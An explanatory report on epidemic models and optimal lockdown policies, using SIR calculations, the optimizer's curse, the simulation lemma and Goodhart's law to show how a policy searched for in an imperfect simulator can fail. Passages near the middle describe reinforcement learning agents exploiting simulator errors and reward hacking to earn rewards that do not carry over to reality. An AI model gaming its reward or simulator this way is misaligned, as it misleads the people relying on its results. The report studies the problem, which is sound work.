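# What pandemic modeling teaches about agents optimizing against imperfect simulators

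## Epidemic models and the search for a best policy

An epidemic model is a simplified description, in equations or computer code, of how an infection spreads through a population. Epidemiologists have built such models for about a century, and governments relied on them during the COVID-19 pandemic when deciding whether to close schools or borders. A model that someone can run forward under different actions, to see what would follow from each, is a simulator. An algorithm can use a simulator to search for the best policy, which is a rule that fixes the action to take in each observed situation, such as "close the schools when weekly cases pass 500". The algorithm tries many policies in the simulator and returns the one that scores best. AI developers do much the same when they train an agent, a program that takes actions, in a simulated environment before using it in a real one. Every simulator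 is wrong somewhere, and a policy may score best because of the simulator's errors. Epidemics are a good place to study this problem because the simplest models are small enough to solve on paper and because people later found out what happened under some of the policies.

### The SIR model

Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, wanted to know whether an epidemic stops only when it runs out of people to infect. They showed that it can stop well before that. The simplest case in their paper is now the standard starting point of the field, the SIR model, which divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered:

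dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

S, I and R are the shares of the population in each group at time t, and they add up to 1. The left-hand sides are their rates of change. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The recovery rate γ is the fraction of infectious people who recover per day, so 1/γ is the average length of the infectious period. S and I are multiplied together because each new infection requires contact between a susceptible person and an infectious one, and the model assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else at the same rate.

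On average, one early case infects β people a day for 1/γ days. The basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, is therefore the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and nobody has changed behavior. Later, some of the people a case meets are already immune, and the number falls to R0 × S, where S is the fraction of the population still susceptible.

*Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2020) takes R0 = 3 and an infectious period of 14 days as rough values for COVID-19. The running case in this report uses these values, which give γ = 1/14 and β = 3/14 (about 0.21) per day.

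At the start S is close to 1, and the second equation shrinks to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. Since β = γR0, infections grow exponentially:

I(t) = I(0) × e^(rt), where r = γ(R0 − 1)

In the running example, r is 2/14, or about 0.143 a day. Infections double every five days and multiply by 2.7 in a week. When R0 is below 1, r is negative and the outbreak dies out.

Finding the height of the peak takes a small trick. Dividing the second equation by the first gets rid of time and leaves dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R0 × S). Integrating this shows that the quantity I + S − (ln S)/R0 keeps the same value for the whole epidemic. At the start S is about 1 and I is about 0, so that value is 1. Infections stop rising when each case infects exactly one other person, which happens at S = 1/R0. Putting that into the constant quantity gives

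peak = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

For R0 = 3, 30% of the population is infectious at the peak, a third is still susceptible, and the rest, about 37%, has recovered. Many more people catch the infection after the peak, and setting I to zero in the same constant quantity shows that about 94% will have had it by the end.

The recovery rate cancels out of the peak formula, so calculating the peak requires only R0 "and a scientific calculator" (*The SIR model of an epidemic*, 2021). If the infectious period is halved while R0 stays at 3, the epidemic runs twice as fast but peaks at the same height.

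Even a model this crude can do surprisingly well. *Epidemics models in Networks* (Pereira, 2025) applies it to a 1978 influenza outbreak at an English boarding school with 763 boys. The boys were infectious for about two days, and the number sick tripled from 25 to 75 between the third and fourth days. Those two facts give an R0 of about 3.2 and a predicted peak of 247 sick boys, against a true peak of 296. Working backwards from the 19 boys who never fell ill gives an R0 of 3.8 and a peak of 293, but nobody could have done that calculation until the outbreak was over. The setting also suits the model, because boys who eat and sleep under one roof mix about as evenly as people do in real life.

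### Adding detail

Many infections have a delay between catching the disease and passing it on. The SEIR model accounts for this by adding a fourth group, people who are exposed but not yet infectious. In the running example, adding an exposed stage of 3.6 days cuts the early growth rate from 0.143 to about 0.09 a day, with R0 still at 3. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used 3.6 days as the average for COVID-19 in a model for the 2025–26 season. Modelers can split the groups further, and CDC's *Scenario Modeling Methods* describes divisions by four age groups, vaccination status, the infecting variant and a level of immunity that wanes with time.

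Agent-based models simulate individuals instead of groups. (The "agents" here are simulated people who do not learn.) Each one might have a home, a job or a school, and a daily routine, and infection passes with some probability when two of them meet. Because chance decides each meeting, two runs of the same model can end differently. Modelers can use these simulations to study things that an average hides, such as how quickly contact tracers must reach people, and the University of Illinois planned its 2020 reopening with a model of this kind. Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* reports that such models require scientists to gather more data, make more assumptions and accept more uncertainty. An SIR model has two parameters, and the effect of each is easy to see. Alamo, Reina and Milla Gata (2020), in *Data-Driven Methods to Monitor, Model, Forecast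 and Control Covid-19 Pandemic*, point out that detailed simulations depend on many parameters, which are hard to choose early in an outbreak, and that the results do not reveal which factors matter. More detail therefore makes a model more realistic in some respects but also makes its mistakes harder to find.

### Forecasts, scenarios and searches

People use these models for at least three different jobs, and a model fit for one can be useless for another.

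The first is forecasting. CDC's *Scenario models* (2026), a set of training slides for public health staff, uses the word only for predictions of disease in the coming days and weeks. A forecast predicts what will actually happen, so anyone can check it a few weeks later.

Scenario modeling differs from forecasting in that it compares outcomes under different assumptions. For the 2025–26 season, CDC ran its COVID-19 model under two assumptions, one with no important new variant and one in which a variant with a moderate ability to evade immunity arrived around November 1. CDC did not offer either run as a prediction. The useful result is the difference between the two, which hospitals can use to judge how much worse a winter to prepare for if the variant arrives. A scenario is harder to check afterwards than a forecast, because its assumptions may never come true.

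Confusing the two jobs did harm in the spring of 2020. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington had fitted a curve to American deaths, assuming that the epidemic would rise and fall as it had in China and Italy and that distancing would work as well as it had in China. According to Quanta Magazine, the White House and others cited the projections in April and May as evidence that the country was past its peak, and some officials used them to justify relaxing stay-at-home orders. But the projected decline depended on people staying at home, so the curve could not be used to predict what would happen once the orders were lifted, however good a forecast it was under lockdown.

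The third job is searching for the best policy. Morris and colleagues did this in the SIR model. They multiplied β by a function b(t), which can take any value between 0 (no transmission) and 1 (life as normal), and allowed it to differ from 1 only during a single period of fixed length. Then they asked which b(t) gives the lowest peak. Comparing two scenarios requires the model to be roughly right about those two, which a person picked and can think through, whereas a search covers every allowed policy, including many that no government has tried and no data describe.

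### The search as a decision problem

Engineers and economists write problems like this in a standard form. At each step the world is in some state. The decision-maker receives an observation, which usually reveals only part of that state, and picks an action. The world moves to a new state according to a transition rule, and the decision-maker collects a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over the whole period, and not merely at the next step. A health ministry and a trained agent both fit the form:

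| | Health ministry | Reinforcement learning agent in an epidemic simulator |
|---|---|---|
| State | Who is susceptible, infectious or immune today | The same facts, held in the computer's memory |
| Observation | Reported cases, test results and hospital admissions, often late | Whatever numbers the programmer passes to the agent |
| Action | School closures, mask rules, contact tracing, lockdowns | A choice from a programmed menu of such measures |
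| Transition | The real epidemic, which happens once | The model's equations or code, run as often as needed |
| Reward | Lives, health and livelihoods, seldom reduced to one number | A formula fixed before training starts |

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In the running case, an agent decides every week how far to cut β. At first it chooses more or less at random. After each simulated epidemic, the training algorithm adds up the rewards and shifts the policy towards actions that came before high totals, and then the epidemic starts again. The algorithm uses the total because closing schools in the second week lowers the reward at once and raises it only a month later, so an agent that maximized each week's reward separately would never learn to do it.

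Alamo and colleagues describe how governments fit into this scheme. They caution that governments can't test policies by trial and error on a real population, so the method depends on a realistic simulator. Researchers have built some for this purpose, such as PandemicSimulator. Alamo and colleagues also cover optimal control, an older branch of mathematics that uses the model's equations to derive conditions the best policy must satisfy. Morris and colleagues took a similar approach and proved that their answer was the best possible. The two methods differ in how they search and in how sure anyone can be of the result, but both judge a policy by how well it does in the model.

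### Where errors enter

An epidemic model can go wrong in the same four places as a navigation app that chooses a driver's route to work.

A model has parameter error when a number in it is wrong. If a navigation app has traffic on the main road moving at 50 kilometers an hour when it actually moves at 30, the map is fine and correcting that value would fix the route. Morris and colleagues cite estimates of R0 for COVID-19 from 2 to 3.5, and over that range the peak formula puts peak infections anywhere from 15% to 36% of the population. They also chose an infectious period of 14 days, while the CDC used 7, in the middle of the reported range. With 7 days in the running example, infections would double in about two and a half days instead of five.

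A worse problem arises if the app sends thousands of drivers down the same quiet side street and cannot represent the jam they cause. No single speed for that street is right, since it is fast until the diverted cars arrive and slow afterwards. This kind of error is called structural misspecification. The form of the model is wrong, for example because a process is missing, and no choice of parameter values can fix it. Such a model can still fit data well. Kermack and McKendrick compared their theory with weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906, and the calculated curve followed the deaths quite well. They treated human plague as a reflection of plague in rats, and on their theory the epidemic faded because too few susceptible rats remained. They warned that none of their assumptions strictly held and that nobody should read the values of the constants off the curve.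 Bacaër (2012), in *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay*, calls the curve the most reproduced figure in books on mathematical epidemiology and argues that the explanation behind it is wrong. Plague came back to Bombay in a seasonal pattern every year from 1897 until at least 1911, and a model with constant rates fits the curve only if those rates take quite unrealistic values. The 1906 epidemic ended because of the season. An official who trusted the curve would have concluded that the city had become safe for a while, but plague returned the next year.

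A model can have the right structure and parameters and still start from a wrong estimate of the current state. The true number of infections in an epidemic is never visible, since many people have mild symptoms or none and others cannot get a test. Quanta Magazine reports that in late January 2020, researchers from Hong Kong working with the Chinese authorities estimated that Wuhan had tens of thousands of cases, when the official count was a couple of thousand. In the running case, infections grow at a rate of 0.143 a day and take 16 days to increase tenfold. A ministry that sees one infection in ten and takes the count at face value is therefore acting on infection numbers that are 16 days out of date.

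The last place an error can enter is the reward. A navigation app minimizes travel time, but a driver with a carsick child might prefer a straighter road that takes ten minutes longer. Better maps would not fix this. Researchers call the score an agent is trained on the proxy reward, and the score that expresses what its designers want the true reward. Morris and colleagues minimized the epidemic's peak because hospitals are under the most strain then, but they acknowledge that the peak is a proxy. They think a better measure would be the total person-days of illness beyond hospital capacity. The two measures can rank policies differently when no available policy keeps the peak within that capacity. It might then be better to accept a slightly higher peak and follow it with full suppression, a plan that a search for the lowest peak would reject.

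## How optimization turns model error into a bad policy

Wherever an error enters a simulator, it ends up in the scores of the policies. For a policy π, the score is

V̂(π) = V(π) + e(π)

V(π) is the value policy π would achieve in reality, and e(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. Suppose the errors average zero across all policies. A policy picked without looking at the scores then has an expected error of zero. But a search returns the policy with the highest simulated value, V̂, and a policy can score highest because its true value is high, because a large error favors it, or both. The simulator therefore tends to overrate the winner, even if it is not optimistic overall.

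### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated the size of this effect for a simple case in which all the options are equally good and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The search then picks the option with the highest error, so the expected overestimate is the average of the highest draw, which is 0.85σ for three options and 1.54σ for ten. The same calculation gives about 2.5σ for 100 options and 3.2σ for 1,000.

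Suppose 1,000 lockdown schedules would all lead to a true peak of 20% of the population infectious, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The schedule with the lowest predicted peak will have a prediction of about 13.5%. A ministry that adopts it will still see a peak of 20%, and will have too few hospital beds if it planned for 13.5%.

This can happen even when the options aren't equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let W be the winner of the search and B the policy that is truly best. W scores at least as high as B, and its true value is no higher than B's, so W's error (its score minus its true value) must be at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because nobody chose B for its score. W's error therefore averages zero or more.

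The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ. With three options whose true values lie one σ apart, the overestimate is 0.54σ and the search finds the best option 73% of the time. At two σ apart, the overestimate is 0.21σ and the search finds the best option 92% of the time. The original paper reported overestimates of 0.22σ and 0.05σ, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected because their own simulation had contained an error.

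A blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the decision may be fine even when the estimate of what it will achieve is inflated. If all the errors are equally large and nothing else distinguishes the options, the highest score is still the best guide available. The choice itself gets worse when the simulator is less reliable for some policies than for others. Suppose a familiar policy has a true value of 1, which the simulator scores exactly, and a number of untried policies are all worth 0 but have errors with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 untried policies, at least one outscores the familiar policy 82% of the time, and with 100 this is practically certain, so a more thorough search produces a worse result.

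Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each score towards what one would have expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for noisier scores. In the example, this would bring the untried policies' scores back down. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities. This is a serious problem when a simulator is missing a process, because nobody knows how large the resulting errors are or which policies they affect.

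The curse is one case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional variant, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on its noise. The harm depends on how often very large errors occur. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the best-scoring options.

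### How small errors grow over time

So far we have taken σ as given. In a simulator that runs for many steps, errors in single steps build up into the error in a policy's score. The simulation lemma, introduced by Kearns and Singh in 2002, limits how large that error can get. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) tightened the limit.

The lemma compares a real and a simulated decision problem with the same states and actions. Both last H steps, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Take any state and any policy, and add up the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next state. This sum is the L1 distance, and the lemma assumes that it never exceeds a number ε_T. It also assumes that the expected rewards at a step never differ by more than ε_R. Then, for every policy,

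|V̂ − V| ≤ ε_R × H + ε_T × H(H − 1)/4

An error in the reward is added once per step, so the total error grows in proportion to the horizon H. A transition error has a larger effect because it can put the simulated system in the wrong state, where every later reward may also be wrong. This can happen at any of the H steps and affect up to H rewards each time, so the total error grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

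A hypothetical ministry earns a reward of 1 for each week an epidemic stays under control. In its simulator, control lasts forever, but in reality the epidemic has a 1% chance each week of escaping for good. The L1 distance is 0.02, because the simulator puts 0.01 too much probability on one state and 0.01 too little on the other. Over 52 weeks the simulated value is 52 and the true value is 40.7, an overestimate of 11.3 weeks. The lemma allows an overestimate of up to 13.3 weeks. Lobel and Parr's sharper bound gives exactly 11.3, and they used a similar two-state example to prove that their bound cannot be improved. Over two years the overestimate is 39 weeks, about three and a half times as large. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites this kind of compounding as the reason some researchers run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time.

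The lemma is little help with the SIR model itself. The model is deterministic, so even a tiny error in the predicted number of infections puts all the probability on a wrong state, and the L1 distance takes its maximum value of 2. But the growth of an error is easy to calculate directly. In the running case, infections grow at 0.143 a day. If R0 is really 3.2 instead of 3, the true growth rate is 10% higher. The forecast is then only about 10% too low after a week, but after 60 days it is too low by a factor of e^(0.0143 × 60), or about 2.4. Starting from one infection per million people, the model predicts about 5,300 per million when the true figure is about 12,400.

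Fresh observations can stop an error from growing. A ministry that updates its simulator with new case counts every week starts each forecast close to the actual state of the epidemic. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested an agent that looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. On a standard task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, the predicted and actual rewards differed little. In an epidemic, though, an agent with a short look-ahead can miss the benefit of closing schools, which appears only after about a month.

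If a simulator scores every policy within ε of its true value, the policy with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best policy, because the simulator can underrate the best policy by up to ε and overrate the chosen one by up to ε. If the search stops at a policy whose score is δ below the highest, the bound becomes 2ε + δ. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) states this bound and points out that a faster search reduces δ but not ε. In a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth argues from the same 2ε bound that approximation alone is not the problem, and that the serious failures happen where the approximation breaks down completely.

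The guarantee depends on the error limit holding for every policy. Modelers usually know a simulator's average error on the data they have, but *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* warns that a low average does not establish a limit for untried policies.

### Searching where nobody has checked the model

The data for checking an epidemic model come from the policies that governments used. A new policy takes the epidemic into different states, and the simulator has to be accurate in those states. A version of the simulation lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the one-step error over the states that the policy visits inside the simulator, so the same simulator can be accurate for one policy and badly wrong for another. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and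 Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a model that is 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which an agent can learn to visit repeatedly.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, and it can arise in two ways. One is that a different process takes over. Suppose modelers correctly estimate the death rate among hospital patients during months when there were beds to spare. A search for the cheapest policy may then choose one that lets admissions far exceed capacity, because the simulator gives patients without a bed the same death rate as patients with one.

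The other possibility is that the model was always too simple, but the simplification did little harm in the usual range. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that can be pictured as choosing the dose of a drug. The benefit rises steadily up to 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all doses, fits a straight line through the origin. The line's typical error is only about 6% of the largest possible benefit. But because the line slopes upward all the way, the search picks the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is close to the best achievable and the true benefit is zero.

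The analyst's error is structural because it comes from using a straight line, so more data would not help, and the analyst already has an unlimited amount. A second line fitted to fresh data would be identical to the first, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. More data does reduce parameter error. If a model has the right form and the data can determine its parameters, a hundred times as much data typically cuts the random error in them to a tenth. In the dosing example, the data even included the doses at which the benefit collapses, but those doses were too rare to affect the fit much, and a straight line could not have represented the collapse anyway.

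Bastani and colleagues then tested how large this effect can be in a realistic setting. They simulated refugees whose chance of finding work depended on the person and on the place, but not on the match between them. With every place filled to capacity, no assignment could do better on average than a random one. They trained prediction models on 33,000 of these refugees, used the models to assign another 1,000 among 43 places, and scored the assignments with the models. The predicted gains in employment were around 60%, but the true gain was zero. Published studies of real refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75% using similar methods. The simulation does not prove those gains false, and one of the teams has since established gains with a method that relies on observed outcomes instead of a model's predictions. But it does show that a large predicted gain is weak evidence when it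 comes from the kind of model used to choose the policy. The practice is common. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from policies chosen this way, of which 53 also used a model to estimate the gain and 35 used the same model for both.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a causal variant, in which the action breaks the relationship the model relies on. A model of wind speeds may be accurate until someone uses it to fill a valley with windmills, which slow the wind. In an epidemic, a ministry might estimate infections from hospital admissions, using a ratio that has held for months. If it then vaccinates the oldest people, admissions fall much faster than infections, and the estimate becomes far too low. People's responses to a policy can break a model in the same way.

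Manheim argues in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that caution works less well against causal mistakes than against regressional and extremal ones. Searching less hard, and checking the model against reality before moving into unfamiliar situations, should limit the regressional and extremal kinds. But a planner that tries to keep its impact small has to predict that impact with the same mistaken causal model.

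### When a wrong model still ranks policies correctly

None of this means that a simulator has to be accurate to be useful. A ministry choosing between two policies does not need to know how many people each would leave infected, only which number is smaller. If the error is the same for every policy, the search returns the best one however large the error is. An even weaker condition is enough. If A is truly better than B, the simulator puts them in the right order as long as

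e(B) − e(A) < V(A) − V(B)

In words, the error may favor the worse policy, but by less than the true gap between the two.

Much of the error is probably shared, because every policy runs through the same equations with the same parameters. Smith and Winkler make this point about plans for developing an oil field, which all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there. If policies share 90% of the variance in their errors, the expected overestimate for the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good policies falls from 3.2σ with independent errors to about 1.0σ. Some errors don't affect the choice of policy at all. Dann and colleagues describe an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but still values every policy correctly.

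In the running case, suppose a simulator with R0 = 3 compares doing nothing with two measures. Distancing by everyone cuts transmission by 40%, and isolating people with symptoms cuts it by 50% in the simulator. Each measure stays in place for the whole epidemic, so the peak formula applies with R0 reduced by the same percentage. Now suppose the simulator has one of two errors, the first harmless and the second harmful. In the first, R0 is really 2.5 and everything else is right. In the second, R0 is right, but the simulator leaves out transmission before symptoms appear. Half of all transmission happens then, so isolation really cuts the total by only 25%.

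| Policy | Simulated peak | True peak if R0 is 2.5 | True peak if half of transmission comes before symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 30.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| Distancing by everyone | 11.8% | 6.3% | 11.8% |
| Isolation of people with symptoms | 6.3% | 2.1% | 19.5% |

With the wrong R0, the simulator's predictions are all too high, by about 5 percentage points on average, but isolation is still the best choice. The peak always rises with R0, so an error in R0 alone can't change the order. The simulator that leaves out a process has a smaller average error, about 4 points, and two of its three predictions are exactly right. But the search then picks isolation, which leads to a peak of 19.5%, when distancing would have kept it to 11.8%.

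The same contrast separates model exploitation from ordinary forecast error. A forecast can miss whether or not anyone optimizes against it, as all three do when R0 is wrong. In model exploitation, a policy scores well in a simulator because it relies on something the simulator gets wrong. Isolation ranks first in the second case only because the simulator omits transmission before symptoms, and adding that transmission would move it out of first place. Exploitation can happen without anyone intending it. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy trained in an imperfect learned model can find transitions that the model misestimates and earn high simulated rewards that do not carry over to the real environment. Reward hacking is a related failure caused by a fault in the reward rather than in the simulated dynamics.

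*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that when policies may change over time without restriction, any simulator that distinguishes between policies must either rank all of them exactly as reality does or get at least one pair backwards. The reversal may not matter in practice, since the pair could be two terrible policies that no search would return, or two good ones that are almost equal.

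The strength of the counterargument therefore depends on which policies the search compares. A four-week school closure and a five-week one probably share most of their error. But a search over every combination of measures also compares policies that rely on quite different parts of the model, and there is much less reason to expect their errors to match.

Whether a simulator's error leads to a bad policy also depends on the reward. A simulator that doubles every death count still ranks policies correctly if the reward counts only deaths, but it can rank them wrongly if the reward also counts the harm closures do. Suppose a ministry thinks a closure is worth that harm only if it prevents at least 600 deaths. The simulator predicts that it will prevent 1,000, but the true number is 500, so the ministry adopts a closure it would have rejected with the right figures.

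An error shared by all policies can still do harm by changing when a measure begins. If a lockdown is set to start when detected infections reach a certain level, the lag from detecting only one infection in ten makes it start 16 days late. That delay is especially harmful for the precisely timed lockdowns that Morris and colleagues derived.

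## Why mathematically optimal epidemic controls are fragile

Morris and colleagues worked out the best single lockdown of limited length in the SIR model, then used the same model to see what happens when the lockdown starts on the wrong day. Even though the epidemic behaves just as the planner expected, a week's delay removes most of the benefit.

### Maintain, then suppress

Morris and colleagues model an idealized government that knows R0 and the recovery rate, and sees exactly how many people are infectious and susceptible. It can also immediately change b, the factor that multiplies the transmission rate, to any value down to zero.

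"Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control" proves that the lockdown with the lowest peak has two phases. During the maintain phase, transmission is multiplied by b = 1/(R0 × S), where S is the susceptible share of the population. Each case then infects one other person on average, so the number of infectious people stays constant while the susceptible share falls. During the suppress phase b = 0, so nobody infects anybody and the infectious people recover. Both phases are needed because infections grow again once the lockdown ends. How high they go depends on how many people are still susceptible, which the maintain phase reduces, and how many are still infectious, which the suppress phase reduces.

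In the running case, the best 28-day lockdown begins when 13.8% of the population is infectious and 78% is still susceptible. The government cuts transmission by 57% at first and eases the reduction to 45% over 17 days. For the remaining 11 days it stops transmission completely, and the infectious share falls to 6.3%. After the lockdown, the infectious share climbs back to 13.8% and then declines for good. Without a lockdown, it would peak at 30%.

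The two peaks are equal because otherwise the government could lower the higher one by changing when the lockdown starts. Starting a little later would lower the rebound, and starting earlier would lower the peak during the lockdown. Morris and colleagues draw the odd conclusion that if no second wave follows a lockdown of limited length, the lockdown started too late, because an earlier one would have had a lower peak.

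A government can get most of the benefit without such fine control. Morris and colleagues found that a single, fixed 28-day cut in transmission does almost as well if the government picks the best strictness and start date. Even complete suppression for 28 days, the crudest option, brings the peak down to 16.1%. But all of these lockdowns have to start at the right time.

### A week late

The table shows the peak share of the population that is infectious in the running case. The figures for the two-phase lockdown are for a government that sticks to its planned schedule of cuts even though the start date was wrong.

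| 28-day lockdown | On time | A week early | A week late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain, then suppress | 13.8% | 20.9% | 23.5% |
| Complete suppression | 16.1% | 23.3% | 25.5% |

Complete suppression is the easier of the two to work through by hand. It leaves the susceptible share unchanged, and since 28 days is two infectious periods, it removes 1 − e^(−2), or 86.5%, of the infectious share. The quantity I + S − (ln S)/R0, which stays constant in an uncontrolled epidemic, drops by the same amount, and so does the later peak:

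rebound peak = 30.0% − 0.865 × (share infectious at the start of the lockdown)

The overall peak is the higher of this rebound and the share already infectious when the lockdown begins. The best time to start is when 16.1% of the population is infectious, because the rebound then reaches the same level. Starting a week earlier, at 7.8%, raises the peak to 23.3%, and starting a week later raises it to 25.5%, the share already infectious by then.

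Early in this epidemic, infections multiply by 2.7 every week. A short lockdown at that stage can't lower the peak much, because hardly anyone is immune and the epidemic starts again afterwards. To be effective, the lockdown has to start after many people have been infected, while infections are still rising quickly. By the time the two-phase lockdown should start, a fifth of the population is no longer susceptible, which has slowed growth a little. A week's delay still raises the infectious share from 13.8% to 23.5%, a factor of 1.7.

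Starting a lockdown a week late raises the peak more than starting it a week early, for two reasons. Infections rise by more percentage points in the week after the best date than in the week before it. And a late start adds that whole rise to the peak, whereas an early start adds only 0.865 points of rebound for each point by which the infectious share falls short of its level on the best date. An early start also leaves the government time to add hospital beds or impose new measures, because the higher peak comes after the lockdown. After a late start, the peak falls on the first day of the lockdown.

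Morris and colleagues write that a week's delay leaves the peak "barely reduced". That is slightly too strong for these values, since the late lockdowns still lower the peak by 4 to 7 percentage points from the uncontrolled 30%, but it is accurate for a faster epidemic. With the 7-day infectious period that the CDC used, complete suppression starting on the right day would lower the peak to about 15%. Starting a week later would barely lower it, because nearly 30% of the population would already be infectious.

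Aiming early doesn't help much either. If complete suppression could start up to a week earlier or later than planned, the best target is about a day before the optimum, and the worst case is still a peak of 24%. Undercounting is even more damaging. A ministry that detects half of all infections and treats its count as complete would start the two-phase lockdown about 11 days late. If it detects one in ten, it would never start the lockdown, because its count would peak at 3% and the plan sets the threshold at 13.8%.

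The fragility comes from having a single short lockdown to use during near-exponential growth, not from the SIR model or an unusually delicate solution. Morris and colleagues deliberately chose the simplest model so that nobody could blame the danger on a complicating factor and hope to remove it by modeling that factor better. The crude lockdown in the table also loses about as much as the optimal one. *Optimizing time-limited non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19 outbreak control* found a best design for every kind of temporary measure it considered, but the best values were often highly sensitive to the model's parameters. They also depended on how a measure takes effect. A measure that is strictest at the beginning should start later than one that tightens gradually, because the strictest moment should fall near the peak of the epidemic.

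### The best date depends on the goal

Even a government with perfect information has to decide what the lockdown is for. Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021), in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, compared three goals: delaying infections, lowering the peak and reducing the total number of people infected. Each has its own best start date. Applied to 28 days of complete suppression in the running case, their reasoning gives these results:

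| Goal | When to start | Peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay infections | At once | 30% | 94% |
| Lowest peak | When 16% are infectious | 16% | 90% |
| Fewest infections | At the natural peak, when 30% are infectious | 30% | 80% |

An immediate 28-day lockdown postpones the epidemic by 42 days, because infections take another 14 days to grow back to where they were, but it changes almost nothing else. Di Lauro and colleagues point to the 2009 influenza pandemic, when many schools closed after their first case and reopened with nearly as many susceptible pupils as before.

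The case for waiting until the peak is less obvious. Infections fall after the peak even without a lockdown, but they start from such a high level that another 27% of the population catch the disease during the decline. A lockdown at the peak prevents about half of those infections. This may explain evidence cited by Di Lauro and colleagues that some American cities that acted later in 1918 had fewer deaths.

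In the running case, the best lockdown date for minimizing the peak is about two weeks from the best date for minimizing infections, and an error of one week is enough to spoil a lockdown. So a search given the wrong one of these goals will return a badly timed policy, even if everything else in the simulator is right.

A single national lockdown date causes a similar problem. Di Lauro and colleagues simulated 100 populations, each with nine loosely connected communities. Lockdowns that each community timed by its own infections did much better than one lockdown for everybody, which reached some communities after their epidemic was over and others before it had begun. In one population, separately timed lockdowns cut the share ever infected from 75% to 63%.

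### Filling the box

Miclo, Spiro and Weibull (2020), in *Optimal epidemic suppression under an ICU constraint*, replaced the time limit on lockdown with a limit on infections. In their model, the government must never let the infectious share of the population exceed a ceiling set by the number of intensive care beds. Within that limit, it tries to restrict people as little as possible, and the burden of each day's restrictions is proportional to the cut in transmission.

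The solution is to do nothing until infections reach the ceiling, then lock down abruptly to keep them at that level. The government relaxes the restrictions as people become immune and ends them when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0, at which point infections would decline anyway. Miclo and colleagues call this "filling the box" because, on a graph of infections over time, the policy fills the space between the time axis and the ceiling while the restrictions last. They argue that "flattening the curve", the popular advice of the time, wastes money because it restricts people while hospital beds are empty.

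With a ceiling of 5% in the running case, infections reach the ceiling when 92.35% of the population is still susceptible. The government cuts transmission by 64% and then eases off. Holding infections constant means that new infections equal recoveries, so the susceptible share falls by 0.05/14, or 0.36% of the population, every day. It has to fall to 33.3%, which takes

(0.9235 − 0.3333) / (0.05/14) ≈ 165 days

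Because the restrictions ease continuously, they add up to only about 70 days of complete lockdown. By the end of the epidemic, about 82% of the population has had the disease.

This policy is also sensitive to timing, because it imposes a lockdown only when hospitals are about to fill. If the lockdown comes a week late, infections reach about 11%, more than twice the ceiling.

Miclo and colleagues assumed that the transmission rate changes only when the government changes it. In reality people become more careful when many others are ill. Alutto, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal control of behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model*, showed that filling the box can still be the best policy when they do. In the version of the paper revised in June 2026, the transmission rate may depend on the susceptible share x and the infectious share y, as long as two conditions hold:

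- The reproduction number rises with x. This leaves room for some pandemic fatigue, in which people relax as the epidemic goes on, provided that growing immunity lowers transmission by more than the fatigue raises it.
- The reproduction number never rises with y, so more illness never leads to riskier behavior.

The proof compares the cost of restrictions today with the cost of the later restrictions they save. If y is the current level of infections and ȳ is the ceiling, a day of complete lockdown now saves at most y/ȳ days of complete lockdown later. At half the ceiling, it saves at most half a day. It can save a full day only when infections are at the ceiling, so any restriction before then costs more than it saves.

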